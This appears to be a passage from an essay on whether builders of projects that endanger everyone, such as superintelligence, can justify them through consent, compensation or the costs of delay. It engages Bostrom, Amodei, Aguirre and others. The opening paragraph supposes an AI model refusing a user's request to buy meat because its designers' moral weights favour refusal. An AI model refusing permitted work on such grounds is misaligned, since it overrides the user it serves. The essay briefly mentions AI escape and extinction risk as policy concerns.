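Experts might also justify their choices without certainty. One method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, scores each option under several moral theories and weights the scores by how likely each theory is to be true. Suppose the assistant's designers are 70% confident that buying meat is fine and that refusing to buy it would be a minor wrong, scored at −1. They are 30% confident that buying it is a serious wrong, scored at −10. Refusing then has an expected score of −0.7 and buying has −3, so the assistant should refuse, even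 though the designers think refusing is probably wrong. Users could reasonably ask why they should live by the designers' probabilities.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and democratic procedures may each be insufficient alone. They suggest combining the two while preventing monopolies, so that people can choose between systems with different values. Like Stanger's proposal to let users move their data, this would help people who dislike a particular system but would not protect bystanders. Having more companies able to build dangerous systems could also worsen the unilateralist's curse.

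## Whether everyone could consent

Bystanders have much less to complain about if they have agreed to a risk. If everyone agreed to a project, it would endanger nobody without permission, so its builder could answer most of the objections to it. It is hard to find a kind of agreement that everyone could give and that would still justify anything.

### What consent does

Consent makes it permissible to do things to people that would otherwise wrong them. A surgeon may cut open a patient who has agreed to an operation, but making the same cut in an unwilling stranger is a serious crime. The patient has waived a right for this operation only. Consent doesn't make the operation a good idea. Someone who knowingly agrees to a pointless operation may be foolish, but the surgeon has not assaulted them.

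A "yes" has this effect only under certain conditions. Meg Leta Jones, a professor of communication, told Dazed that consent must be "specific, informed, freely given, and revocable". The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, illustrates the first condition with a borrowed car, where permission to use it for one errand doesn't cover every journey. A patient who doesn't know that a drug is experimental hasn't agreed to an experiment. Consent is also invalid if it is given under threat or if the person has no power to refuse, as when a surgeon will operate whatever the patient says.

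People can validly consent to something irreversible, such as an amputation, because they can change their minds until the surgeon begins. In principle, they could consent to an irreversible project in the same way, but they would need to know when their last chance to withdraw was, and builders often can't tell them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent became a firm requirement in medicine only during the twentieth century, replacing an older assumption that the doctor knows best. In 1947, after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, American judges set out the Nuremberg Code, which states that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential".

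A doctor needs a patient's consent even when the doctor knows best. A competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion and die, and a doctor who gave it anyway would wrong her even though it saved her life. So a builder who expects to cure most diseases can't treat the cures as a substitute for consent. The builder needs either consent or a reason why this case is different from medicine.

### Asking 8 billion people

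Suppose that a builder asks everyone in the world, and that the project is so attractive that each person is 99.9999% likely to agree. With 8 billion people, the builder should still expect about 8,000 refusals. If people decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is

0.999999<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>−3475</sup>

Written out, that is a decimal point followed by 3,474 zeros and then a 4. For an even chance of unanimity, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion. People influence one another, which changes the chance of unanimity but not the expected number of refusals, which is still 8,000.

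Many people could not give valid consent. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and tens of millions of people have dementia. Parents and guardians can consent on their behalf, but mainly to things that serve the dependant's interests. A parent may consent to a child's operation, but may not volunteer the child for a dangerous experiment that only helps other people.

Requiring unanimity gives each person a veto, and would have let one person stop the eradication of smallpox. The builder of a local project can often get around a veto. A railway company, for example, can choose another route or raise its offer until the last landowner sells. A project that affects everyone can't avoid anyone, so each of the 8,000 could block it or demand a fortune not to.

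Hansson argues that attempts to transfer informed consent from medicine to engineering, land-use planning and business have failed, partly because of this veto. He also points out that a surgeon knows who the patient is, whereas a company often can't say exactly whom its project will affect. That problem is less serious when a technology affects everyone alive, but it still applies to people not yet born.

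Hansson's most important objection is that informed consent lets people only accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should also help develop the alternatives. In the 1920s, an official could have asked motorists whether they would accept lead in their petrol to stop engines from knocking. A better discussion would have included ethanol, which engineers already knew could solve the same problem. Hansson accepts that informed consent may still suit a company's dealings with individuals, such as its customers and employees. For example, the manufacturer could have warned each worker who handled the lead additive and let them refuse.

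One person's refusal is not enough to make a project wrong. If it were, removing lead from petrol would have been wrong as soon as one person objected. Rost reports that prominent researchers have called developing superintelligence without "explicit humanity-wide consent" an impermissible imposition. If that means the consent of every human being, the demand amounts to a permanent ban. If it means the approval of most people or most governments, it may be reasonable, but the people who voted no will not have consented.

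The builder of a project that affects everyone also loses the defense that the people it endangers have all agreed to it.

### Consent by taking part

Because explicit consent is so hard to get, philosophers have looked for weaker kinds. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) compares explicit consent with tacit consent, which people give by their conduct, and hypothetical consent, which they would give under suitable conditions.

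In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke held that nobody comes under a government's authority without consenting. Hardly anyone he knew had sworn to obey a government, so he argued that people consent tacitly by enjoying any part of its territory, whether they inherit an estate, lodge somewhere for a week or only travel on the highway. They must obey the law for as long as they do so, but they remain free to give up their property and go elsewhere.

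David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country. He compared the labourer to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would drown if he left it. Staying aboard doesn't show that the man freely consents to the captain's authority. Hume thought people can consent by their conduct only if they believe the matter depends on their choice.

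Tacit consent can still be genuine. Simmons gives the example of a chairman who tells the board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the members' silence counts as consent because they know what he is asking, have time to answer and can object without suffering for it.

Some people claim that the public has consented in this way to what AI companies are doing, because so many people use their products. The journalist Sigal Samuel calls this claim very misleading in an article for Vox (2024, *Objection 1*). She accepts that ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months of its launch and that many of them really liked it. But she argues that few users know the downsides of these systems, including how much energy they consume. Others use certain technologies because they feel they have to. Samuel says she would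 not be on X if it didn't seem important for her job. She also argues that people who consent to using a chatbot have not thereby consented to the larger project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she describes as a general-purpose reasoning machine that outstrips humans.

The first two points are weaker than the third. A passenger can validly agree to a flight without knowing how much fuel the airline burns, because informed consent mainly requires people to know what they are agreeing to undergo. Pressure to keep up with colleagues is usually too mild to count as coercion. The third point, about scope, is decisive. A motorist who bought leaded petrol in 1930 agreed to pay for a tank of fuel. The purchase did not authorise the company to put lead in the air of every city, and no buyer could have consented to that on a pedestrian's behalf.

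A defender of the companies could reply that customers know what their money funds, since several leading AI companies say openly that they want to build AGI and subscriptions help to pay for the attempt. This weakens the complaint of an enthusiast who pays in the hope that the companies succeed, but not anyone else's. ChatGPT's first 100 million users were about one in 80 of the world's people. Far more people use chatbots now, but they can't consent on behalf of other people.

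Samuel also discusses the claim that the public is too ignorant to tell innovators what to do. Its supporters often quote Henry Ford as saying that customers would have asked him for faster horses, though he probably never said it. The claim that the public is too ignorant is hard to reconcile with the claim that users have consented. If people understand too little to be consulted about AGI, they also understand too little to have agreed to it by opening an app.

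### What people would agree to

Chung and Schiff quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as expecting AI to require "some change" to the social contract. Modern philosophers usually use this phrase to mean terms that people would accept under fair conditions, not an agreement anyone alive has signed. Rawls, for example, asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own wealth, talents or religion, and so could not favour themselves. A builder could similarly argue that everyone would agree to the project if they understood it and thought about it impartially.

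The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied to Rawls in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday because she didn't know its value. On Tuesday she learns that it is valuable. A court can't make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because she would have agreed on Monday.

Dworkin did think that hypothetical agreement could help to show that a rule is fair. Suppose two people playing cards discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player can fairly say, "You would have agreed to abandon the hand if we had discussed this before we started." The winning player should give way because that rule is fair, not because of a promise he never made.

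A builder who says that everyone would agree therefore has to show that the project's terms are fair to each person. Ex ante and ex post contractualists disagree about what that requires, and calling the result consent doesn't settle their dispute. Chung and Schiff compare the current governance of AI with the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, and conclude that it falls short of all five. Their clearest examples concern government decisions about individuals. Immigration authorities, for instance, have used opaque risk models to turn applicants away without giving them a meaningful chance to contest the decision. Those examples show how a government can fail to justify a particular use of AI, but we can't infer from them whether people would accept a project with much larger benefits and dangers.

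Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient. But they try to find out what that patient would want, and if she carries a card refusing blood transfusions, they should respect it. They are also justified in guessing, because they can't wake her and ask. Developers of a new technology can ask people, at least through surveys, and Samuel says that polls show most Americans do not want AGI.

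David Estlund offers another way to do without actual consent in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Most people accept that forced consent doesn't count. Estlund suggests that a refusal can also not count if it was wrong to refuse. In one of his examples, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says. Even if Joe refuses, he is under her authority, because he ought to have accepted it. Estlund calls this normative consent.

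Estlund rejects the inference that people who know best may therefore give orders, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. Rost cites this fallacy against the idea that a superintelligence would be entitled to govern because it made better decisions. The flight attendant's training helps explain why Joe should listen, but the emergency and the needs of the injured also matter.

Estlund's idea of normative consent can't justify everything that people would be wrong to refuse. In Waldron's example, a lottery winner would be wrong to give nothing to a desperate charity, but the charity may not take the money as though the winner had agreed. Normative consent is most convincing when the need is urgent, accepting is only a small burden, and somebody has to coordinate people.

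Normative consent may therefore justify some projects that affect everyone. In the 1980s, a motorist who wanted to keep leaded petrol because an old car ran better on it would have been wrong to insist while the lead was damaging children. But a mother who refuses to accept a 10% chance that her children will be killed, in return for better medicine, does nothing wrong. Her refusal might be wrong if the chance were one in a billion and the cures were certain. A builder can appeal to normative consent only after showing that the danger is small enough and the benefit large enough to make refusal wrong. This is mostly an argument about harms and benefits, but it is stricter than adding them up because it has to succeed for each person.

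### Paying people instead of asking them

Nozick thought individuals have very strong rights, but he did not think people need everyone's permission before they take a risk. A driver might injure almost anyone, and can't identify the future victim beforehand to negotiate. If the law banned every act that might injure someone, people could do very little. Nozick therefore considered allowing people to take such risks if they compensate anyone they injure.

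Chung and Schiff object that Nozick looks for injustice in individual transactions and so misses harms to people who never made one, such as those whom data brokers profile without dealing with them. Nozick partly answers this in his discussion of risk, which covers what people owe to strangers with whom they have no agreement.

By full compensation, Nozick meant enough to leave victims no worse off than if the injury had never happened. He had reasons not to let people violate any right they liked as long as they paid this amount. If anyone could break your arm and pay you afterwards, you would live in fear, and you would receive nothing for that fear if nobody attacked you. Full compensation also denies victims a share of the gains. Suppose a field is worth $100,000 to its owner and $500,000 to a company. In a voluntary sale, the owner could bargain for part of the difference. If the company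 took the field and compensated her afterwards, it would owe her only $100,000.

A builder who endangers everyone and promises to pay for any damage is proposing similarly one-sided terms, even if the promise is sincere. When the possible damage includes death, the promise may also be impossible to keep. Nozick pointed out that if nobody can compensate a victim for an injury, allowing people to inflict it on condition that they pay compensation amounts to prohibiting it. A company can at least pay the families of people who die in an accident, but there would be nobody left to compensate after an extinction.

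Compensation also stops adding to deterrence once the damage exceeds what a company is worth. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that in court, whether it kills a hundred thousand people or a hundred million. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, tries to address this problem for AI systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would make their developers strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Executives could face personal and sometimes criminal liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and judges could halt dangerous work before it caused harm. He hopes this would discourage companies from building such systems until they were safe. But he concludes that liability is not the right way to prevent risks on this scale, and that governments will also need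 to regulate developers and limit how much computing power they use.

A builder could instead pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, a figure based on what people will accept in exchange for small risks. At that rate, the builder of Project B, the imaginary project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, would owe each person $13, or about $100 billion altogether, which the largest technology companies could afford. At a 10% risk, the builder would owe $1.3 million a person, or about $10 quadrillion altogether, roughly a hundred times the world's annual output. Even that is probably too low, because people tend to demand more for each extra unit of risk as the danger grows, and some would not accept any price for endangering everyone they love.

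The builder might offer people a share of future profits instead of cash. Some would consider that a good bargain, since they would be rich if the project succeeded. But others would not, and if the builder has to find out who accepts, he again faces the problem of getting everyone's consent.

Nozick's views on compensation also offer builders some protection. He thought people who ban a risky activity for their own safety may have to compensate those the ban disadvantages. If a town forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, it should help with the extra cost of getting around. But he limited this to common activities that are important in people's lives. Nobody has to compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on strangers. Building a machine that might kill everyone is much closer to roulette than to driving. A researcher whose harmless work fell under a badly written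 ban would have a better claim to compensation.

### People who do not exist yet

Hume observed that if one generation of humans left the world all at once and another replaced it, as happens with silkworms and butterflies, the newcomers could choose their own form of government. But people are born at different times into a society that already exists. About 130 million people are born each year, and none of them agreed beforehand to the technologies they will live with.

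Critics of a project sometimes object that future generations have not consented to it. But they have not consented to living without the project, or any cures it might have produced, either. If their lack of consent ruled out building the project, it would also rule out abandoning it.

Bioethicists have had a similar argument about germ-line engineering, which changes genes that a person's descendants will inherit. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) concludes that informed consent gives no reason to restrict it, and thinks the whole debate over the consent of future generations rests on philosophical confusion. This seems right as long as we keep consent separate from welfare. Giving all of one's descendants a painful disease would be terrible because of the pain, and it would be just as terrible if nobody had ever thought of asking for consent.

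Imagining what future people would say doesn't help much. Parfit pointed out that large social changes affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations, different people exist than would have existed otherwise. So a builder who imagines asking future people has to decide which ones to ask. Those who would exist only if the project went ahead may well be glad it did. Someone born on Hume's ship might love the sea, but that would not justify having carried the first passenger aboard without his consent.

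Future people's freedom to choose is a better reason for caution. If this generation decides not to build something, the next can usually reverse that decision, whereas an irreversible project takes the choice away. Aguirre makes the related argument that waiting has a large advantage over rushing, since people could still build AGI once they knew how to make it safe. That advantage would be smaller if waiting also permanently closed off options, as it does for people who die in the meantime.

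### Consent and danger in the case against superintelligence

Opponents of superintelligence often complain that nobody asked the public. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Émile Torres accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of unleashing AI on the world "without our permission or consent". Altman once seemed to share this concern. In 2016 he told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI planned to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he were an outsider he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him.

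Torres fairly criticizes the companies for never asking people whether they want chatbots. The companies have sought some public input, though. In 2023, for example, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose principles for how a chatbot should behave, but it did not ask them whether the company should build more powerful ones.

A podcast guest quoted in Daily Maverick complained that six people were deciding the future of eight billion without their consent, and that the leaders of top AI laboratories would admit to seeing a 20% chance of human extinction. These are two complaints, one about consent and one about danger. To separate them, we can imagine a superintelligence that was certain to be safe but was built without asking the public, and then one that everyone had agreed to but that was still likely to kill them.

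Aguirre gives grounds for objecting in both cases. He calls it "deeply wrong" to leave nearly all of humanity out of the discussion, and he wants humanity as a whole to decide whether to build systems more powerful than controllable tools. In "The choice before us", the closing chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he leaves open the possibility of going further, but only with strong safety guarantees and after "a meaningful global dialogue".

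Most of his case, though, concerns harm. He thinks developing AGI on the current path would very probably lead to some combination of severe social disruption, war between great powers, loss of control and runaway superintelligence. If he believed none of this would happen, he could still demand that the public have a say, but he would have much less reason to demand hard limits on computing power. He also does not ask for each person's consent. His plan starts with the American and Chinese governments each deciding not to build superintelligence and then making an agreement with other countries. That would be a collective decision that many people would disagree with.

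Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their case for halting frontier AI on the prediction in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a review in Arc, they want the halt now but think that a safe superintelligence would be desirable and that people might eventually be able to build a benevolent one, perhaps after re-engineering themselves to be more intelligent. On that account, they object to the danger, not to superintelligence itself. A unanimous vote to build it would not answer their objection, because the vote would not make it any safer.

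The strength of an argument from harm depends on its forecast. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1% will be much less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares. An argument from consent alone would not depend on the forecast, but it would also rule out printing and the car.

The two arguments are stronger together. People need to give more explicit permission when they have more to lose, which is why a surgeon needs a signed form before opening a patient's chest but a nurse doesn't need one to take a temperature. Everyone has a great deal to lose from even a small chance of extinction, so people who think Yudkowsky and Soares are too pessimistic can still believe that builders of superintelligence need some kind of public authorisation. Because getting everyone's consent is impossible, that authorisation would have to come from a procedure with the authority to bind people who refuse.

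## Whether stopping a project also imposes on everyone

The hardest objection for critics of the toleration argument is that a government that forbids a project also makes a decision for people who never agreed to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers cured only a few years later. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a law that held AI back for ten years would put many other families in his position without their agreement. So if a builder needs public authorisation because the project affects everyone, people who want to stop it seem to need authorisation too.

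### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Cardiovascular disease kills roughly 19 million of them and cancer about 10 million. If a project would eventually halve cancer deaths, each year of delay means about 5 million more deaths, or nearly 14,000 a day.

Those deaths will certainly happen without a cure, but we can only forecast how many of them the project would prevent. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have had drugs that cure it for over seventy years. Someone who blames a ban for 5 million deaths a year has to show that the project would produce the cures, that patients would get them, and that safer research would not have found them nearly as soon.

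The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped describe the unilateralist's curse, has made the most careful case that delay is harmful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The patient may die in surgery but will die without it.

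His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

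This holds for any risk below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%, which is still well above the 10% risk that many experts reportedly fear.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer, since few people think the only choices are now and never. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of research removes a tenth of what remains. On his simplest formula, the best delay is about eight months, which lowers the risk to about 19%. Another year of research would remove a little under 2 percentage points of risk, but people would lose about as much from ordinary deaths during that year as they would gain from the lower risk.

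That result depends on an assumption that makes waiting look more harmful than it is. Bostrom gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which matches an average remaining life of 40 years. The real figure is about 1 in 130, because most people alive today are far from old age. If we start from the real death rate and let it rise slowly as those people age, the same reasoning gives a delay of about ten years, until the risk is near 7%.

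Bostrom's later models are more cautious in some respects. They account for the fact that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. But throughout the paper he counts only people who already exist. He mentions a 2003 article in which he showed that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

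The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation without preventing other patients from having it, whereas a decision about superintelligence would apply to everyone. Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict here, since someone who is old or seriously ill has reason to want an early launch, while someone young and healthy has more time to wait for better odds. He says his results are relevant considerations but do not by themselves support any particular policy. They do show that nobody can defend a ban by assuming that delay does no harm.

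### The presumption of liberty

If building and banning both affect everyone, it matters which side has to justify itself. Liberals have traditionally put the burden on whoever would restrict freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) traces this idea from Locke and Mill to Feinberg and Rawls. In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg argues that legislators should leave citizens free rather than impose a duty on them, other things being equal. Gaus makes the broader claim, which the encyclopedia calls the Fundamental Liberal Principle, that freedom is the starting point in morality, so anyone who would limit it has to give a reason, especially if they would use force.

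*Liberty Does Not Require Permission* (Meany, 2026), an essay for the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, applies the presumption to government intervention in general. Meany complains that people ask whether a restriction would be useful before they ask whether anyone has the right to impose it. On this view, the builder of a new technology need not say anything while critics try to make their case.

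Gaus supports the presumption with an example from the philosopher Stanley Benn. Alan is sitting on a public beach, splitting pebbles. If Betty demands that he justify this, he can reasonably ignore her. But if she handcuffs him to make him stop, she owes him a justification, and she can't excuse herself by pointing out that he never justified splitting pebbles.

Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, deny that this example establishes a general presumption. They argue that liberty is the only thing at stake in the example, and that any moral concern will seem to deserve the benefit of the doubt when we imagine that it is the only relevant one. They also dispute experiments in which Gaus and the philosopher Shaun Nichols tried to show that most people share his reaction.

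Even if the example establishes a presumption, it gives little help to the builder of a project that affects everyone. Benn sided with Alan because splitting pebbles did not interfere with Betty. If the chips were flying into her eyes, she could demand an explanation too. Locke described natural freedom as acting "without asking leave, or depending on the Will of any other Man". A company that can endanger everyone without asking leave makes everyone else depend on its will. Meany's question about who has the right to impose a restriction applies equally to imposing a risk.

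So both sides interfere, and each owes the other a reason. But a ban is certain to interfere with the builder, and the government may have to use the police to enforce it. The project will interfere with other people only if something goes wrong, or if it changes their lives in ways they can't avoid. The presumption therefore still counts against a ban that rests on a vague fear. It has little force beyond that, because Feinberg's version applies only when other things are equal, and good evidence of a serious danger makes them unequal. A right-to-compute law like Montana's requires far more of the government than the presumption does.

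### Killing, letting die and stopping a rescue

Most people think killing is harder to justify than letting die, which gives critics of the project another reason to favor a ban, even if building superintelligence and banning it both impose on everyone. If superintelligence kills people, its builder will have killed them, whereas a government whose ban delays a cure only lets patients die of their disease.

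The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated the difference in 1984 with a driver hurrying to save five people from a rising tide. If the driver hears that one person is drowning somewhere else, she may carry on and let him die, because she can't save everyone. But if a man is trapped on the only road to the beach, she may not run him over to reach the five, even though five people would live and one would die in both cases.

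A builder who endangers the public to cure the sick looks like the second driver. But a government that bans a promising medical project resembles a stranger who holds back a swimmer about to reach a drowning child. Holding the swimmer back is much worse than failing to attempt a rescue, so legislators can't excuse the ban by saying that they merely let nature take its course.

Stopping a rescuer isn't always wrong. A police officer would be right to block the road in front of Foot's second driver, even though this would prevent a rescue. So whether people may stop a rescue depends partly on whether the rescuer was entitled to carry it out. If the driver had only a tiny chance of hitting anyone, she could go ahead, as ambulance drivers do every day. The difference between doing and allowing puts a heavier burden on the builder than a simple count of deaths would, but we still need to know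 how large the risk is and who bears it.

The people the project endangers are also largely the people it might rescue. Foot's trapped man gains nothing from the rescue of the other five, whereas almost everyone might gain from a cure for cancer. This overlap makes the project somewhat easier to justify to the people it endangers, though it does not amount to their consent.

The critics' position would be much weaker if the project endangered only volunteers. A dying patient can reasonably complain if a government stops her from taking an experimental drug, because that prevents her from saving herself and protects nobody else. Her complaint is weaker if the drug can't be made without endangering her neighbours' children.

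### When precaution forbids everything

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised another common defence of bans, a strong version of the precautionary principle. Under this principle, governments should regulate any activity that might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein argues that the principle gives no guidance because there are risks on every side. If regulators apply it consistently, it forbids them both to act and to do nothing.

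One of Sunstein's examples is the approval of new drugs. A regulator who insists on years of testing protects patients from dangerous medicines, but other patients die while they wait for good ones. He thinks people overlook these deaths because they pay attention to more visible dangers. A drug that causes birth defects makes headlines, while the victims of a delayed drug seldom learn that it could have saved them.

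Delaying superintelligence might kill people, just as building it might. Someone who opposes building it for that reason therefore has to answer Sunstein's objection that "better safe than sorry" doesn't help us choose when both options could be unsafe.

But Sunstein proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes. When regulators can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, they may take special care to avoid the worst one, as long as they also consider what would be lost by doing so. This rule does not forbid every course, because some outcomes are much worse than others. Sixty-two million deaths a year is a dreadful loss, but people have long lived with comparable losses and kept looking for cures, which nobody could do after extinction. A critic can use that difference to defend a delay if the delay would make extinction less likely.

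### Markets that voters can correct

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein doubt that advanced AI calls for any drastic departure from ordinary liberal government. In their 2026 paper *Liberalism Forever*, they argue that the best system for the far future is the one that rich democracies already use, "free markets, governed democratically to fix market failures". They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism and wrongly concluded that only a new kind of society could solve them. Voters instead addressed those problems by taxing the rich and building welfare states.

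As part of their case, Goldstein and Salib extend Hayek's point that prices gather knowledge scattered among many people. They add that competition makes firms innovate, and that elections let people remove bad governments without bloodshed. They are also wary of proposals for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would postpone irreversible steps and think about its values. They note that an economy growing 3% a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in two centuries. Governments would have to stop that growth to keep the world steady during the reflection, and Goldstein and Salib wonder whether this would mean banning space settlement and AI development.

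This argument supports a permission for private builders that voters can limit, not a right to be left alone. A company may build and sell without first proving that its product is good for the world. But the case for markets holds only where they work properly, and one way they fail is by producing externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside a transaction. When that happens, Goldstein and Salib want democratic governments to correct the market with tools such as taxes and liability for damage. They also approve of breaking up companies that gain too much power. To show that a democracy would remain responsive to its citizens, they imagine a single private company that owns all AI labour and observe that voters could easily seize it or regulate it heavily. They do not recommend this, but nothing in their theory gives the company a right to object.

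Goldstein and Salib's argument is weakest for projects that affect everyone. They say externalities could become enormous as the population grows only if local effects reached everybody, which "is almost never true". A car crash, for example, hurts people nearby. Most technologies are like this, but leaded petrol was an exception, and superintelligence would be a far worse one if it is as dangerous as many experts fear. Goldstein and Salib also say that externalities are failures to bargain, which would shrink if bargaining became easy enough. At present nobody can bargain with 8 billion people, and liability would be no use after human extinction.

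Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because it treats every policy as provisional, so that voters who can't identify the best policy beforehand can still notice a bad one and throw it out. This is a good reason to let a company try something reversible, and for voters to look closely at a project that would deprive them of the chance to change their minds. Similarly, voters can seize a company only while their government is stronger than the company. A liberal who accepts everything Goldstein and Salib say about institutions could therefore still support a temporary ban on one project, provided a democratic government imposed it and could lift it.

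### When waiting is worth the cost

Economists use the term "option value" for what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 100, and a 10% chance of being disastrous, in which case it loses 1,000. The expected value of building it now is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

So it is better never to build than to build now. But suppose that waiting costs 5 and reveals which case holds. The builder can then go ahead only if the project is safe, and the expected value of waiting is

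0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85

If waiting reveals nothing, the builder faces the same bad gamble as before and should still refuse it, having lost 5.

| | If the project is safe (90%) | If it is disastrous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | −10 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, find out, build only if safe | 95 | −5 | 85 |
| Wait, find out nothing, do not build | −5 | −5 | −5 |
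| Wait, find out nothing, build anyway | 95 | −1,005 | −15 |

Waiting is better than never building as long as the chance of finding out whether the project is safe is above about 1 in 18, so it is worthwhile here even if we will probably learn nothing. The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. If a test always passes safe projects but catches only half of the disastrous ones, waiting for the test and building if the project passes is worth 35.

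The example supports delay only if people use the time to investigate and the risk is large enough. A permanent ban is worth 0, far less than 85, and a pause without any investigation is worth even less. If the chance of disaster were below 0.5%, building immediately would be better than giving up 5 to investigate first.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds safety tests to his model. The best plan is then for developers to launch soon if the system keeps passing its tests and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than launch on a fixed date. He warns that this is worthwhile only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on bad results. The tests he imagines are also too crude to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, though they can usually identify a terrible system.

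He expects researchers to learn the most once they have the finished system to study, so he would have them finish it quickly and then pause before general deployment. This makes sense if the system is safe while it stays in the laboratory. If it could escape or someone could steal it, part of the danger would come before the pause.

The real harm from waiting could be much higher than 5. Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong, several of them plausible. Research might move to military programmes or to less cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, developers might make a sudden and more dangerous leap when the pause ended. A short pause might become a permanent ban. A world authority strong enough to enforce one everywhere could threaten people's freedom, so the critics' remedy might recreate the unchecked power they object to. Anyone who proposes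 a delay should therefore say what people will learn from it and how it will end.

### Whether someone else will build it anyway

Defenders of AI companies often argue that waiting is also pointless if a rival builds the same thing in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He accepts that the industry should slow down, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

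The argument can mean that one builder's choice makes no difference, or that this builder would do the job better than whoever took its place. The first version is a poor excuse. A hired killer can't defend himself by saying that the client would have found someone else, even if that is true, because he still committed the murder.

The second version is easier to defend. In Bernard Williams's 1973 example, an unemployed chemist called George is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the work much more enthusiastically. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. But George has at least one reason to consider the job, which is that by taking it he might slow the research down.

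That reason depends on George taking the other man's place. If the laboratory hired them both, it would have two chemists. Suppose a careful AI company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless rival has a 20% chance. If the careful company replaces the rival, the risk falls from 20% to 10%. If both build and their chances are independent, the risk rises to 28%. Competition could raise it further, because each company has a reason to hurry when the other is close behind.

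Amodei answers that a careful company can improve its rivals by example, in a "race to the top" where good practices attract talented staff and other companies copy them to compete. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei tends to assert, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

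Every company can say the same about the others, and each company that acts on it makes the others' prediction come true. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that intense competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace together, rather than concluding that everyone should carry on. An account from Fudan University describes a report with a similar message, that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than one that laboratories in several countries joined and could verify.

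The claim that others will build the technology anyway is a reason to doubt that stopping unilaterally will help, but not to oppose an agreement that would stop the others too. A company that sincerely believes the claim should want such an agreement. The argument for continuing would be stronger if governments tried and failed to reach one. Even some of Amodei's critics accept this. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. But if China were determined to race regardless, he would want American developers to resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race.

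### Anthropic's training delay

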